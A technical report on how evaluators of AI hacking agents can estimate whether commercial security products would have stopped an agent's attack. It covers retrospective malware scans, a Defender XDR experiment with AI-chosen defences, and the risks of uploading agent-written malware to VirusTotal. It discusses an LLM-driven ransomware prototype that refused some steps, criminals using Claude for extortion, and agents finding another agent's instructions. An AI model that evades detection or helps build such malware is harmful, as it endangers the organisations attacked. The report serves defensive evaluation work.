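In an invented example run, an agent takes 20 actions to steal a company's customer records. It reads an administrator's password from a configuration file at action 8 and copies the records at action 18. Actions 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 14, 17 and 19 each leave a file that a service can scan. The other 12, including the two thefts, are logins, searches and standard Windows commands.

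The evaluator scans the eight files with one engine on the day of the run and again a week later.

| | First scan | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged actions | 6, 12 and 17 | 2, 6, 12, 14 and 17 |
| Share if the product would have flagged none of the other 12 | 3/20 = 15% | 5/20 = 25% |
| Share if it would have flagged all of the other 12 | (3 + 12)/20 = 75% | (5 + 12)/20 = 85% |
| Earliest flagged file | Action 6 | Action 2 |

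At the first scan, the engine flags 3 of 8 files, or 37.5%. This percentage can't be applied to the whole run because the 12 actions without files are different in kind. The product could have flagged anywhere from none to all of those 12, so the share for the whole run is between 15% and 75%.

This range depends on the assumption that the installed product would have flagged the same three files and none of the other five. The lower limit falls to 0% if the product might have missed those three, and the upper limit rises to 100% if it might have caught the other five while they ran.

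The range is 60 percentage points wide for both scans because 12 of the 20 actions are unknown each time. More engines or repeated scans can't narrow it, but replaying the run's telemetry can. If a replay covers six of the unknown actions and the rules flag one of them, the product would have flagged between 4 and 10 of the 20 actions (20% to 50%), assuming the live rules would have behaved the same way.

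Other evidence conflicts on where in the range the true figure lies. Products in the Picus simulations blocked quiet reconnaissance only about one time in ten, which suggests a figure near the bottom. But a product may raise an alert for something it doesn't block, and network scanning and failed logins exposed most of the attackers in the experiments by Balassone and colleagues. Legitimate administration also looks much like an attack that uses standard tools. According to Forrester, MITRE dropped one of its 2025 blocking tests because the two were too hard to tell apart.

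The first flagged action is uncertain too. On the same assumption, the first scan places it at action 6 or earlier, possibly as early as action 1, which left no file. The later scan places it at action 2 or earlier, before the agent had achieved much. The first scan is the better guide, though, because the vendor may have learned to recognise the file from action 2 only after the run.

Whether an alert can stop an action also depends on when it arrives. If the agent takes one action a minute and an alert arrives 4 minutes after action 6, the agent has reached action 10 and already has the administrator's password. Disabling the account or changing the password could still protect the customer records. With an 11-minute delay, the agent has reached action 17, and the defenders have about a minute left. With a 24-minute delay, the run is over. If the agent took ten minutes per action, it would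 complete only about one more action during an 11-minute delay, and the alert would arrive before it read the password.

### False alarms and uncertain responses

Suppose the engine also flags 20% of matched harmless programs. Some of the three flags from the first scan may then be reactions to the packaging. If *x* of the eight files contain something the engine specifically recognises, and it flags 20% of the rest anyway, then

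*x* + 0.2(8 − *x*) = 3

and *x* is 1.75. The range for the share of actions that the product would have specifically recognised becomes 1.75/20 to 13.75/20, or about 9% to 69%. On average, 1.25 of the three flags come from the packaging, so the flag at action 6 has roughly a 42% chance of being one of them. In that case the first specific detection among the files would come at action 12 or later.

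Eight files are too few to settle whether the engine recognised anything specific in these programs. An engine that recognised nothing specific would still flag three or more of eight files about 20% of the time. It would flag five or more only about 1% of the time, so the scan a week later is much stronger evidence that the engine recognised something by then.

False alarms also affect the response, since a company may set a rule to alert only if it often misfires. Products that block too readily cause problems that some tests don't show. eSecurity Planet notes that MITRE's early detection tests didn't track false alarms, which let vendors use more sensitive settings than customers might. In 2025 MITRE included a test with only harmless activity, and three of the 11 vendors blocked some of it.

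To estimate the chance that the run would have failed, the evaluator has to put numbers on the remaining premises. For a single flag, suppose that:

- the installed product would have flagged the file too with a chance of 80%;
- the detection would have come in time with a chance of 70%;
- somebody or something would have acted with a chance of 50%;
- the response would have ended the attack with a chance of 60%.

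If each figure is the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that one flag would have ended the run is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 17%.

If each of the three flags had an independent 16.8% chance of ending the run, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − (1 − 0.168)^3, or 42%. But the same product, settings and staff would have handled all three. If the company ignored one alert because nobody was on duty, it would probably have ignored the others too. If the flags always succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 17%. Using the same figure for every flag also overstates the chance, since a detection at action 17 leaves almost no time to stop the run.

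If the company has learned to ignore flags caused by packaging, the chance for each flag falls from 17% to about 10%, and the range for all three becomes roughly 10% to 27%. These figures exclude the 12 actions without files, any of which could have exposed the agent, so they aren't upper limits on the chance of failure.

In a range built from virtual machines, evaluators could measure how often a block would have ended the attack. They could restore the network and the agent's transcript to the moment before action 6, delete the program as a security product would, and let the agent continue. They could repeat this 20 times and count how often the agent still reached the customer records. They would also need 20 repetitions without a block, because agents sometimes fail by chance. If the agent failed in 12 of 20 attempts with the block and 4 of 20 without it, the block would account for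 about 8 of the failures. Each type of response needs its own set of repetitions, because deleting one file and isolating the whole machine could have very different effects.

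## What a commercial product recorded during live attacks

In an experiment by Prinos and Brush, an automated attacker broke into a small network 20 times over nine days while Microsoft Defender XDR monitored it. Defender XDR combines Microsoft's EDR product with signals from user accounts, email and other services. Its records can be checked against the attacker's log.

### How the experiment worked

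The network had eight virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud, seven running Windows and one running Linux. It was based on Game of Active Directory, a public practice network. Active Directory is the system that Windows networks use to manage accounts and permissions. The machines belonged to three linked groups with separate administrators, so the attacker had to steal credentials in one group to reach the next.

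The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration tester, which attacks a customer's network with permission to find its weaknesses. Horizon3.ai, which employs Prinos and Brush, sells NodeZero and a feature of it that checks how well a customer's EDR product responds. The company therefore benefits if people believe that these products need outside testing. But many of the experiment's figures come from Defender's records, which Horizon3 doesn't produce.

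Prinos and Brush designed the experiment to test AI defenders. In each of four pairs of trials, NodeZero first ran one baseline attack on a network with no added protections. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small security model from Cisco, then separately chose Defender settings to strengthen the network, and NodeZero attacked again after each change. The four baselines and 16 later attacks produced about 2,388 events in NodeZero's log.

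Prinos and Brush switched off cloud-delivered protection and sample submission because Microsoft's cloud changes independently of the settings they were testing. This left Defender's antivirus with only its local checks. Its EDR functions stayed connected, and automatic response stayed at its default of full automation. The experiment shows how a connected EDR product responds to a whole attack, but it can't show how many more files the cloud would have caught, which is the main thing a retrospective scan is meant to recover.

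### High detection, little prevention

In the baseline and final attacks, the product recorded some kind of detection for between 86.1% and 100% of matched events, but recorded any prevention for at most 15.4%. One possible reason for the low prevention rate is that alerts about single steps don't give a product enough confidence to act, a conclusion by Shen and colleagues that Prinos and Brush cite as background.

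The detection figures are shares of matched events, most of which must be something other than NodeZero's own actions. Each attack had between 560 and 4,260 matched events, while NodeZero logged only about 2,388 events in all 20 attacks. Most of the matched events are probably Defender's records. If so, a high detection share is almost automatic, because a detection product's records usually contain detections. The figures therefore don't show that Defender noticed at least 86% of what NodeZero did. The attack with the lowest detection share, 86.1%, also had the highest prevention share, so it wasn't necessarily Defender's worst performance.

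Two of the settings the AI defenders chose are more informative because Prinos and Brush compared them with particular kinds of attacker action. Both are attack surface reduction rules, which block behaviour that attackers often rely on. One protects the Windows process that holds login credentials, and the other restricts two common ways of running commands on another machine.

| Rule | Relevant attacker actions | Times the rule fired | Ratio |
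|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 370 | 55 | 15% |
| Remote commands | 66 | 47 | 71% |

Even 15% overstates the detection rate. Ordinary Windows service processes set off 38 of the 55 credential-theft records, and Microsoft's cloud-management software set off another four. The rule was mostly reacting to harmless activity that coincided with an attack. An evaluator who counted any alert near an attacker's action as a detection would have credited the rule with detecting actions it missed.

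The remote-command rule mostly fired on processes that NodeZero had started, and the 71% figure may understate how well it worked. Microsoft's *Monitor attack surface reduction (ASR) rule activity* states that, for these rules, the search tool shows each process only once an hour, with the time of the first event. If a process triggers the rule at 10:02, 10:20 and 10:50, the customer sees one record, at 10:02. An evaluator looking for a response to the 10:50 action would find no record near that time.

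These problems also affect the two rules' median delays of 8 to 24 minutes. Neither rule logged a block within a minute of a matching attacker action. But the credential-theft rule's delay usually runs from an attacker's action to an unrelated event, so it is a poor measure of how fast Defender reacts. Evaluators who need a realistic delay should use only alerts they have traced to the attacker's own processes.

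### Blocks that a file scan would not predict

In the 16 attacks after the baselines, Defender recorded 4,707 blocks from its automatic containment and 51 from rules chosen by the AI defenders. When Defender contains a user account, it stops that account from reaching other protected machines but doesn't disable it. According to Microsoft, Defender bases this decision on signals from the whole incident rather than on a single suspicious file. A later scan of NodeZero's programs could therefore classify every file correctly and still fail to predict the containment blocks, which made up about 99% of the total.

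The number of blocks is also a poor measure of how much of the attack Defender stopped. According to Microsoft, Defender logs a containment event each time it blocks an attempt because an account is already contained, not when it decides to contain the account. One decision can produce hundreds of events if the attacker keeps trying. An agent that gives up after two failures would produce far fewer events than one that tries every machine on the network, even if Defender made the same decision in both cases.

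Containment also depended on which account the attacker used. In the later attacks where Defender contained an account, it was essentially only the one NodeZero first broke in with. Defender didn't contain the administrator and other user accounts whose credentials NodeZero also used. An AI agent that ran the same programs but entered through a different account might have had a different result.

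NodeZero's log provided a partial check on Defender's records. It showed 15 cases in which a program reached a machine but something prevented it from running. For 13 of these, Defender had recorded a block on the same machine within five minutes. The other two were missing from the Defender records that Prinos and Brush searched. With only 15 cases, the true share of interventions missing from the records could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Because a product's records aren't a complete list of what it stopped, evaluators should compare them with the attacker's log before judging a later scan against them.

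### The same network two days apart

Prinos and Brush ran a baseline attack on 18 May 2026 and another on 20 May, using the same network with no added protections. Containment events rose from 111 in the first run to 991 in the second, and some kinds appeared for the first time. Prinos and Brush attribute the rise to changes in Defender's automatic response, which they had not reconfigured.

Such changes are plausible, because Microsoft updates its detectors continuously and releases new ones in stages. But leftover alerts may have contributed. Defender's record of earlier attacks had already spoiled some early trials, and Prinos and Brush introduced a full cleanup between attacks only after running both baselines. The cleanup resolved old alerts and incidents, released isolated machines and reset each machine's risk score. Restoring the virtual machines from snapshots would not have done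 this, because Microsoft's servers store the alerts and risk scores. Somebody still had to release contained user accounts by hand in Defender's web portal.

After the cleanup began, the next two baselines had only 2 and 71 containment events, which suggests that old alerts had affected earlier counts. Counts still varied widely. In the last pair of trials, the Cisco model's only decision was to leave one protection off, so the network was as exposed as in the baseline, yet containment events rose from 71 to 924. In the other trial from the same baseline, Claude had added three protections, and containment events fell to 34.

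NodeZero could have caused some of this variation, because it doesn't always take the same route, use the same credentials or act at the same pace. The experiment can't show how much of the variation came from NodeZero's choices, from changes in Defender or from anything the cleanup missed. Finding out would require repeating an identical attack many times.

*Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments*, by Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues (2021), used open-source detection tools on a scripted nine-step attack against a small simulated company. The researchers ran the attack 40 times on two laptops, restoring every machine from a snapshot each time. The tools detected four steps in each of the 20 runs with Windows' default logging, and six in each of the 20 runs with more detailed logging. They never detected the attacker's screen capture, search for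 documents or final launch of a hidden program.

The same steps were detected each time, but the number of alerts varied. The first step produced about 124 alerts, and the average number for one type of alert differed between the two laptops, probably because the network monitor dropped a few packets. Evaluators should therefore compare which actions led to an alert rather than how many alerts each run produced. The consistent detections also suggest that a scripted attack and full resets can remove most of the variation when the detection rules stay fixed, although the vendor of a commercial product can still change things on its side.

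A single live run is therefore a weak standard for judging a retrospective scan. The same scan verdicts might have seemed to overestimate blocking if an evaluator had compared them with Defender's behaviour on 18 May, and to underestimate it if the comparison had been with 20 May.

### Testing later verdicts against live ones

The most direct test of whether retrospective scanning works would be to run the same attack in two copies of a range, one isolated and one connected to the security vendor. The evaluator would scan the isolated copy's artifacts afterwards and compare the verdicts with what the connected product did during the attack.

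As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of a live product's results with those of a later scan for a whole attack. AV-Comparatives' offline and online scans cover only single files. NVIDIA describes an isolated environment with CrowdStrike's Falcon sensors, in which AI agents attack again after defenders add new detections. This tests whether the detections still work against an attacker that adapts, but it doesn't compare live results with those of a later scan.

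The design below combines Uetz and colleagues' script and resets, Prinos and Brush's cleanup and matching, and AMTSO's guidance on cloud products.

1. **Record an attack.** Choose a run in which the agent used only tools that are already public, and turn its commands into a script with the original timing. Uetz and colleagues recommend recording and replaying activity when an experiment depends on exact timing. A script also can't improvise, which makes it much safer than a live agent on a connected network.
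2. **Build four copies of the range from the same snapshots.** Keep one isolated and equip it like the range that evaluators normally use. Install the commercial product on two others and connect them to the vendor. Leave the fourth without a security product, to confirm that the script still works.
3. **Limit the connections.** AMTSO suggests a filter that lets the product reach only the addresses it needs, and a log of all the traffic. It also warns that filtering can change how the product behaves if it interferes with what the product observes.
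4. **Start all the copies together.** AMTSO advises testing in parallel because a product tested later has had more time to learn about a threat.
5. **Run the attack in two modes.** First set the product to record without blocking and switch off its automatic response, so that the script can reach the end. Then restore the machines, clear the old alerts and repeat the attack with blocking and automatic response on.
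6. **Scan the isolated copy's artifacts and replay its logs.** The person who matches the results to actions shouldn't know what the live product detected.
7. **Clean up and repeat.** Reset the machines and the vendor's records of them, including contained accounts, and check the risk scores before starting again. Run a script of harmless administrative work too, to measure false alarms.

The second connected copy shows how much two live results differ for an identical attack. Each copy should have its own customer account with the vendor, because Defender could otherwise combine alerts from both into one incident. Separate accounts might receive new detectors on different days, but this also happens to real companies, so the measured variation should include it.

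Using public tools avoids putting new malware into circulation. It also makes uploads by the connected copies less likely to change the later verdicts, since the vendor has probably analysed these tools already. To check whether uploads still affect the verdicts, evaluators could scan the isolated copy's files before the connected attack in half of the repetitions and after it in the other half. In the scan-first repetitions, the isolated and connected copies could not start simultaneously.

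### Comparing the results

Suppose the script has 40 actions. The numbers in this example are invented, and "flagged later" means a file scan or a log replay flagged the action.

| | Live alert | No live alert |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged later | 12 | 5 |
| Not flagged later | 8 | 15 |

The live product raised alerts for 20 of the 40 actions (50%), and the later check flagged 17 (42.5%). The results differed on 13 actions. The later check missed 8 of the 20 actions that had raised live alerts, and 5 of the 17 actions it flagged had raised none. Reporting only the totals would make the later check seem more accurate than it was.

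The two methods agree on 27 actions. If they were unrelated, they would still agree on about 20 by chance, because

(17 × 20 + 23 × 20) / 40 = 20

Suppose the two connected copies agree with each other on 34 actions. A second live run is then 14 actions better than chance and the later check is 7 better, so by this measure the later check recovers about half of the information that another live run would provide. Without the second connected copy, an evaluator might compare the later check's 27 with a perfect score of 40, which even the live product couldn't reach.

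Evaluators should report file scans and log replays both separately and together, because most of the agreement may come from the replay when an attack uses few files. In runs with blocking on, they should count interventions from both the product's records and the script's own log. Otherwise a missing record, like the two Prinos and Brush found, would make a correct later verdict look like a false alarm.

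Repeating one script 20 times would show how consistently the product responds, but it would test only one attack. Actions within an attack depend on one another, so 40 actions aren't 40 independent comparisons. A useful test would need many different attacks, including some that use stolen passwords and standard administrative tools instead of malware. It would also need repeating as the vendor updates the product, and its results would apply mainly to the product and settings tested.

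A script can't show how an agent would respond to a block. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time in undefended networks and 0% to 55% of the time with AI defenders in place. Measuring such an effect requires live agents. The twin ranges measure only whether later verdicts match live detections.

A poor result would probably be more informative than a good one. Vendors know public attack tools well, so these tools should be among the easiest programs to judge correctly in a later scan. If the later verdicts often disagreed with the live product's, evaluators would have little reason to trust later scans of programs that an agent had just written. Close agreement would support using later scans for familiar tools, but their accuracy on new programs would remain unknown.

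## What happens when new malware reaches a public multiscanner

Unlike a public attack tool, a program written by an AI agent may exist nowhere outside the run. An evaluator who uploads it to VirusTotal gets a verdict but also gives strangers access to it. VirusTotal's rules and three cases in which sensitive malware reached the service show what can happen next.

### Who receives an uploaded file

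VirusTotal began as an exchange between its users and antivirus companies. According to VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016), anyone could send a suspicious file and get back results from several engines, and the companies got new malware that helped them improve their products. Google now owns the service, and the exchange continues. VirusTotal's *How it works* explains that access to a file and its results depends on who is asking.

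| Who | What they can get |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The scan report and other users' comments |
| Security companies whose tools examine the file | The results, and access to the file |
| Paying customers | A detailed search of VirusTotal's collection, and downloads of files |

Only paying Enterprise customers can download an uploaded file from VirusTotal or search for similar files. A customer who finds one of an agent's programs could therefore look for others from the same run.

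VirusTotal's legal terms allow wider sharing than its website offers. Google Cloud's *SecOps Service Specific Terms*, which now cover VirusTotal, let Google share submitted files to improve its own products and its partners'. Submitters also agree to share files with a "community" that includes members of the public. They grant a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy, modify and distribute each file, and agree to upload only what they wish to share publicly. They also confirm that they have the right to share the file, which may not be true if an agent copied part of a commercial program into a program it wrote.

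Customers who download files also agree to use them only to protect their own organisation and not to pass them on. Google can suspend a customer who uses files for anything else, but only if it learns of the misuse.

The terms also bar customers from publicly attributing a result to a particular vendor without that vendor's written permission. Evaluators without permission can keep the engine names in their own records and publish labels such as "engine A". Customers also need Google's written consent to publish benchmark tests of its security services, and it isn't clear whether a detection rate for an agent's programs counts as such a test.

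VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service* (2021) banned using the service to test antivirus scanners. The current terms omit that ban but still limit use to detecting and preventing threats. An evaluation of AI agents arguably fits that purpose, and an evaluator could ask Google to confirm this in writing.

### What deletion can undo

VirusTotal asks anyone who has uploaded a confidential file by accident to use its contact form. It says it will do what it can to protect the user's privacy, but it doesn't promise to delete the file or recover copies. Under Google Cloud's terms, Google can remove any file at any time. It generally leaves contributions in place unless they are illegal, violate someone's rights, serve a malicious purpose or break the agreement.

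Removing a file from VirusTotal can stop further downloads, but it doesn't delete copies that vendors and customers have already saved. Customers must delete everything they downloaded when their contract ends, but the terms don't require them to delete a particular file because its submitter has changed their mind. Vendors also keep any detection rules they wrote after studying the file.

Removing malware from a public multiscanner may not contain it. In 2017, attackers used Triton, malware that targets industrial safety controllers, against a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant's controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were designed to shut it down when conditions became dangerous. That December, Schneider reportedly uploaded a key file of the malware to VirusTotal. VirusTotal removed the file on request, but somebody had already copied it elsewhere.

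An evaluator who uploads a file by mistake should still ask for its removal immediately, because more people can copy it the longer it stays available. But nobody should upload a file assuming that a later request will make it private again.

### Ransomware 3.0 becomes PromptLock

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at New York University (NYU). The program contains plain-English instructions instead of the ready-made attack code found in ordinary ransomware. When it runs, it sends these instructions to a language model, which writes code to survey the machine and pick out valuable files. The model then chooses whether to copy, encrypt or destroy the files, and writes a ransom note.

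The researchers tested the prototype on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. For each machine they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files and planted ten sensitive files in each set. They used two models that anyone can download. The smaller model identified 63% of the planted files on average and the larger one 69%. Both almost always chose the type of attack the researchers expected for the machine.

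The larger model often refused to write code that would display the contents of sensitive files, and succeeded at that step in only 10% to 40% of attempts. The smaller model refused less often but made more mistakes. Its encryption code ran successfully in eight cases but followed the intended method in only one of them. The prototype couldn't spread to other machines or gain higher privileges, because the researchers had left those abilities out.

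In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, Raz said that the team uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing and that no major antivirus vendor detected it. ESET found the program there on 25 August 2025. CyberScoop reported that ESET knew only that the upload came from somewhere in the United States at that point.

ESET (2025) named the program PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET had seen no attacks using PromptLock and thought the program was a proof of concept or unfinished work. On 3 September, ESET updated the announcement to say that the NYU researchers had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled the samples it had found. It still called the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

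Raz and colleagues write that they released no usable ransomware samples and kept their files within controlled test environments. Yet ESET lists seven samples for Windows and Linux, which it found on a service that lets paying customers download files. Both statements can be true if the samples don't work outside a laboratory, and NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* reports that the program doesn't. But the researchers designed it to work with many models and model servers, so someone with the right skills might be able to adapt a copy.

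The team also withheld scripts, requests to the model and records of the program's behaviour, because it feared that attackers would use them. The upload partly defeated this precaution, since ESET could read the program's built-in instructions from the file. But Raz and colleagues printed their instructions to the model in an appendix, so the upload probably gave attackers little that the paper didn't.

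### COSMICENERGY and the Russian exercise

In December 2021, a user in Russia uploaded malware designed to disrupt electricity supplies to a public multiscanner. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, described it in May 2023 under the name COSMICENERGY. According to WaterISAC's *OT/ICS Threat Awareness*, the malware interacts with devices that electricity companies in Europe, the Middle East and Asia commonly use to control their networks remotely. The Record compares it to Industroyer, which Russia used against Ukraine's power grid in 2016 and 2022.

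Mandiant found a comment in the code that mentioned "Solar Polygon". "Polygon" is a common Russian term for a testing ground. CyberScoop reported that the only match Mandiant found was a Russian government project for cybersecurity training and exercises in responding to power cuts. Mandiant suggested that a contractor may have developed the malware for simulated power disruptions hosted by Rostelecom-Solar, a Russian cybersecurity company, according to Industrial Cyber's *CosmicEnergy OT malware linked to Russian emergency response exercises*.

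If that is right, COSMICENERGY is the closest known precedent for an attack program from a cyber range reaching a public multiscanner. But The CyberWire reports that Mandiant also said it had too little evidence to determine the malware's origin or purpose. A different attacker might have reused code from the range, and the comment doesn't rule this out, because it could easily have been copied with the code.

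Specialists also disagreed about the danger. SC Media reports that Mandiant considered the malware a plausible threat to electricity networks because attackers use tools made for authorised tests. Dragos (2023), an industrial security company, concluded that it was not an immediate threat. Dragos found errors and immature code, saw no evidence that the malware had been used in attacks, and thought it probably came from a training exercise or from work on detection.

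According to SecurityWeek, errors kept one COSMICENERGY component from running properly, and another ran but needed more work. COSMICENERGY also hard-coded some settings that an attacker could change in Industroyer.

Mandiant publicly described the malware 17 months after it was uploaded. Some vendors may have detected the file sooner, but an upload doesn't guarantee a prompt warning. During those months, customers with download access could have obtained malware that most electricity companies hadn't heard of.

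### Would an upload help attackers?

The argument against uploading has three premises: people outside the evaluation get access to the file, some of them would misuse it, and the file gives them something they lack.

VirusTotal's documentation supports the first premise. Access costs money and comes with conditions, which excludes many casual attackers. But the risk of a leak depends on how many people have access as well as how trustworthy each one is. Suppose 500 people can download a file, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. These numbers are invented, but the copying of Triton shows that a file can leave VirusTotal quickly.

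The second premise has less direct evidence. No known attack appears to have used a copy of Ransomware 3.0, COSMICENERGY or the Triton file taken from VirusTotal. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who learned from one of these files would have no reason to say so. Mandiant's point about tools made for authorised tests is better evidence because it describes what attackers already do with similar programs.

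The third premise separates harmless uploads from dangerous ones. Attackers gain nothing from another copy of a tool they can already download, but they could gain a lot from a working attack on a software flaw that nobody has fixed. Triton, by contrast, was valuable because few people have both the specialised knowledge and the equipment needed to develop malware for safety controllers.

### What defenders gain

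Vendors can write detection rules after studying an upload, as the Ransomware 3.0 case suggests. By Raz's account, no major vendor detected it at first, but ESET analysed the samples and then listed them under its own detection names. Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it led people to discuss defences against a kind of attack they hadn't seen before.

The value of a new detection rule depends on whether anybody will attack with that file or a similar one. Attackers had already used Triton, so better detection could have protected other plants. But if a program exists only in an evaluator's range, a rule for that exact file has no attack to stop unless the upload itself lets the file spread.

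The rule could still be useful if other people's agents write similar programs. Raz and colleagues found that the models never produced identical code twice, even from the same instructions, so a fingerprint of one program would probably not match the next, though a rule based on behaviour might. Evaluators can also get much of the same benefit by giving vendors a sample without making it available to every paying customer.

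### Attackers with their own AI

Another reply is that attackers can ask a language model for their own malware, so they don't need the evaluator's files. Infosecurity Magazine describes a criminal who used Claude to develop and distribute several versions of ransomware. CyberScoop reports a separate case in which a criminal used Claude to help steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* contrasts the academic prototype with the criminals who were already using AI.

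The reply works well for Ransomware 3.0, because an attacker who could use the uploaded program could probably afford to build something like it. The program's models are free to download, and a complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which Raz and colleagues priced at about $0.70 on a commercial service.

It works less well for tests of the most capable models. AISI has tested models without the developers' misuse filters, and on one range it let agents use more than 4,000 times as many tokens as a run of Ransomware 3.0. Some evaluators also test models before release. An attacker may be unable to get the same help from the public version of a model, so a program that an AI wrote in such a test could still be worth stealing.

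The advantage is temporary, because attackers will find it easier to produce the program themselves as similar models become available to everyone. An evaluator who keeps a file private for a year may therefore be able to upload it at much less risk, but the verdict will be weak evidence of whether scanners would have detected the file on the day of the run.

### Tools that fit only one range

Many of an agent's scripts would be useless outside the range. For example, a script may log in to a machine at a private network address with a password that the range's builders invented. COSMICENERGY's fixed settings limited it in a similar way.

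If the script exploits a flaw in widely used software, an attacker can still replace the address and password and reuse the rest. Errors in malware also offer less protection than they did when Dragos examined COSMICENERGY, because an attacker could ask a model to repair somebody else's broken program. The Ransomware 3.0 prototype used a similar process. It checked whether each piece of code had worked and, if not, sent feedback to the model so that it could try again.

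Evaluators should therefore judge a script by the hardest thing it does. A script that exploits an unknown flaw in a common product is dangerous even if every address in it is wrong, whereas one that only copies files after logging in with a known password gives an attacker almost nothing, wherever it can run.

### Which files suit a public upload

The three premises lead to different choices for different artifacts.

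| Artifact | What it could add for an attacker | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| An unaltered public tool | Almost nothing | Look up its hash first, since a report probably exists |
| A simple program that a public model can readily write | Little | Upload it after checking for private information |
| A script that works only with the range's addresses and passwords | Little, unless it contains a new method | Have somebody review the method, and keep any sensitive details private |
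| A working attack on a flaw without a fix | A great deal | Don't upload it publicly; tell the software's maker |
| Working malware for industrial or safety equipment | A great deal, because few people can build it | Don't upload it publicly |
| A new attack program from an unreleased model, or one without its usual filters | Possibly a great deal | Keep it private until a specialist has reviewed it |

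The case for uploading is strongest for the simple, familiar programs in the first two rows, but evaluators learn least from these. They most want to know how vendors respond to new programs, which are the riskiest to upload.

ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* warns that some organisations may not realise how many other businesses can obtain the files they upload. Operators may still want some automation, because a run can leave hundreds of files. A safer automatic system would only look up hashes, and would hold every unknown file until a person approved its upload. The reviewer needs the agent's transcript as well as the file, because a short script can depend on a serious flaw that the agent found earlier in the run.

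### False threat reports

An upload can mislead people even if nobody misuses the file. VirusTotal's users see the program but not the experiment that produced it. An agent's ransomware is built to do what criminal ransomware does, so an analyst who finds it has good reason to suspect that a criminal made it.

ESET said in its announcement that nobody had seen PromptLock in an attack, but CyberScoop and Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* both said ESET had reported it "in the wild", which usually means in use by real attackers. Raz thought this description was one reason the story spread so widely. ESET issued its correction about a week after the announcement, and Infosecurity Magazine added an update to its article.

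A correct entry can also add research to records of AI threats. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classes the prototype as a hazard, meaning a credible risk that has not caused harm. Anyone counting such entries to measure criminal use of AI would need to exclude those that came from researchers.

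False or uncertain reports take up defenders' time. Although Dragos thought COSMICENERGY probably came from training or detection work, it still advised industrial companies to ask their suppliers about a particular database product, audit their database servers and watch for certain alerts. Some of these checks may have been worthwhile anyway, but defenders had to consider them because of this file.

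The PromptLock confusion ended quickly because the researchers came forward. Nobody has publicly come forward about COSMICENERGY, and its origin remains uncertain. An evaluator who uploaded files from many runs could cause a larger misunderstanding than either case. If dozens of related programs appeared on VirusTotal within a few days, analysts might mistake them for a criminal group's new campaign.

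Evaluators can reduce this risk by posting a comment under the file to identify it as research and give a contact address. VirusTotal lets users post public comments on files. The evaluator should save the first-scan verdict before posting, in case the comment influences how vendors treat the file. Adding a label inside the program would be worse for the evaluation because it would change the file's hash and perhaps its verdict.

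An analyst may download a copy through an automatic search and never see the comment, so evaluators should also keep a private list of hashes of the files they upload. If a vendor later announces a new threat, the evaluators can check the list and, if they find a match, contact the vendor the same day.

### Details of the range inside the file

The file may also reveal how the range works. Agents often write machine names, network addresses, account names and passwords directly into their scripts. A program's comments might name the model under test or describe the task. Even the file name can reveal such details, because VirusTotal displays the name from the latest submission and lets users search by name.

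A VirusTotal customer can find a lot of sensitive material in uploaded files. *Malware Scanning Services Containers for Sensitive Business Information* reports that a researcher named Neis wrote search rules for VirusTotal's collection and retrieved thousands of emails marked confidential, company business plans, and 800 FBI alerts with restrictions on sharing. Neis said that uploaded documents also contained plenty of private keys and login details for company networks.

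Invented passwords are harmless unless they also work outside the sealed range, for example because the range's builders reused them on the server that manages the virtual machines. A range that imitates a real company can also contain the company's actual network plan or documents. Google's terms prohibit uploading personal data, and confidential data without lawful permission, so such files may be unsuitable for VirusTotal even if the program itself is harmless.

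A leak can also spoil the range as a test. If an agent's script contains the route to the final target, anyone who gets the script can learn part of the solution. Later models could learn it too if the script is posted on a public website and ends up in their training data. Agents with internet access might also find the script directly, as agents found an earlier agent's instructions in AISI's July 2026 incident.

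Evaluators can prepare for this when they build the range. They can use invented company data, give every machine a password used nowhere else, and keep a list of the range's names and addresses. Before an upload, a program can search each artifact for anything on the list. Simple text searches won't find details inside compressed or encrypted parts of a file, so a file that passes may still contain private information.

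Removing a password from a file's contents before upload changes the file's hash and may change the scanner's verdict. If the evaluator needs to scan the exact file and it contains private details, they need a scanning method that doesn't share it.

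## Getting a verdict without releasing the file

Evaluators can examine a dangerous program without uploading it publicly. Withholding the file keeps it private and stops the vendor from learning from it, but it also rules out a full analysis in the vendor's cloud, so evaluators usually miss part of the detection they want to measure.

| Route | Who receives the file | What comes back | What is missing |
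|---|---|---|---|
| Hash lookup | Nobody | An existing report, if there is one | Any verdict on a new file |
| VirusTotal Private Scanning | VirusTotal | Sandbox results, rule matches, similar files | Antivirus verdicts |
| Multiscanner on the evaluator's premises | Nobody | Verdicts from many local engines | Most cloud detection |
| Hosted multiscanner in private mode | The service's operator | Verdicts from many engines | Probably most cloud detection |
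| One connected product with sample upload off | Nobody, but the vendor gets metadata | That product's alert or block | Cloud analysis of the file itself |
| Private sandbox | The operator, or nobody if it runs on the premises | A record of the program's behaviour | An installed product's verdict |
| Agreement with a vendor | One vendor | Potentially its full cloud verdict | Other vendors' verdicts |

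### What a hash lookup can find

A hash lookup checks whether a service already has a report on a file. If the agent downloaded a well-known tool and used it unchanged, the lookup will probably return verdicts from many engines. VirusTotal also shows how many different sources have submitted the file, which helps indicate how widely it circulates. The evaluator can then request a new scan of the copy that VirusTotal already has.

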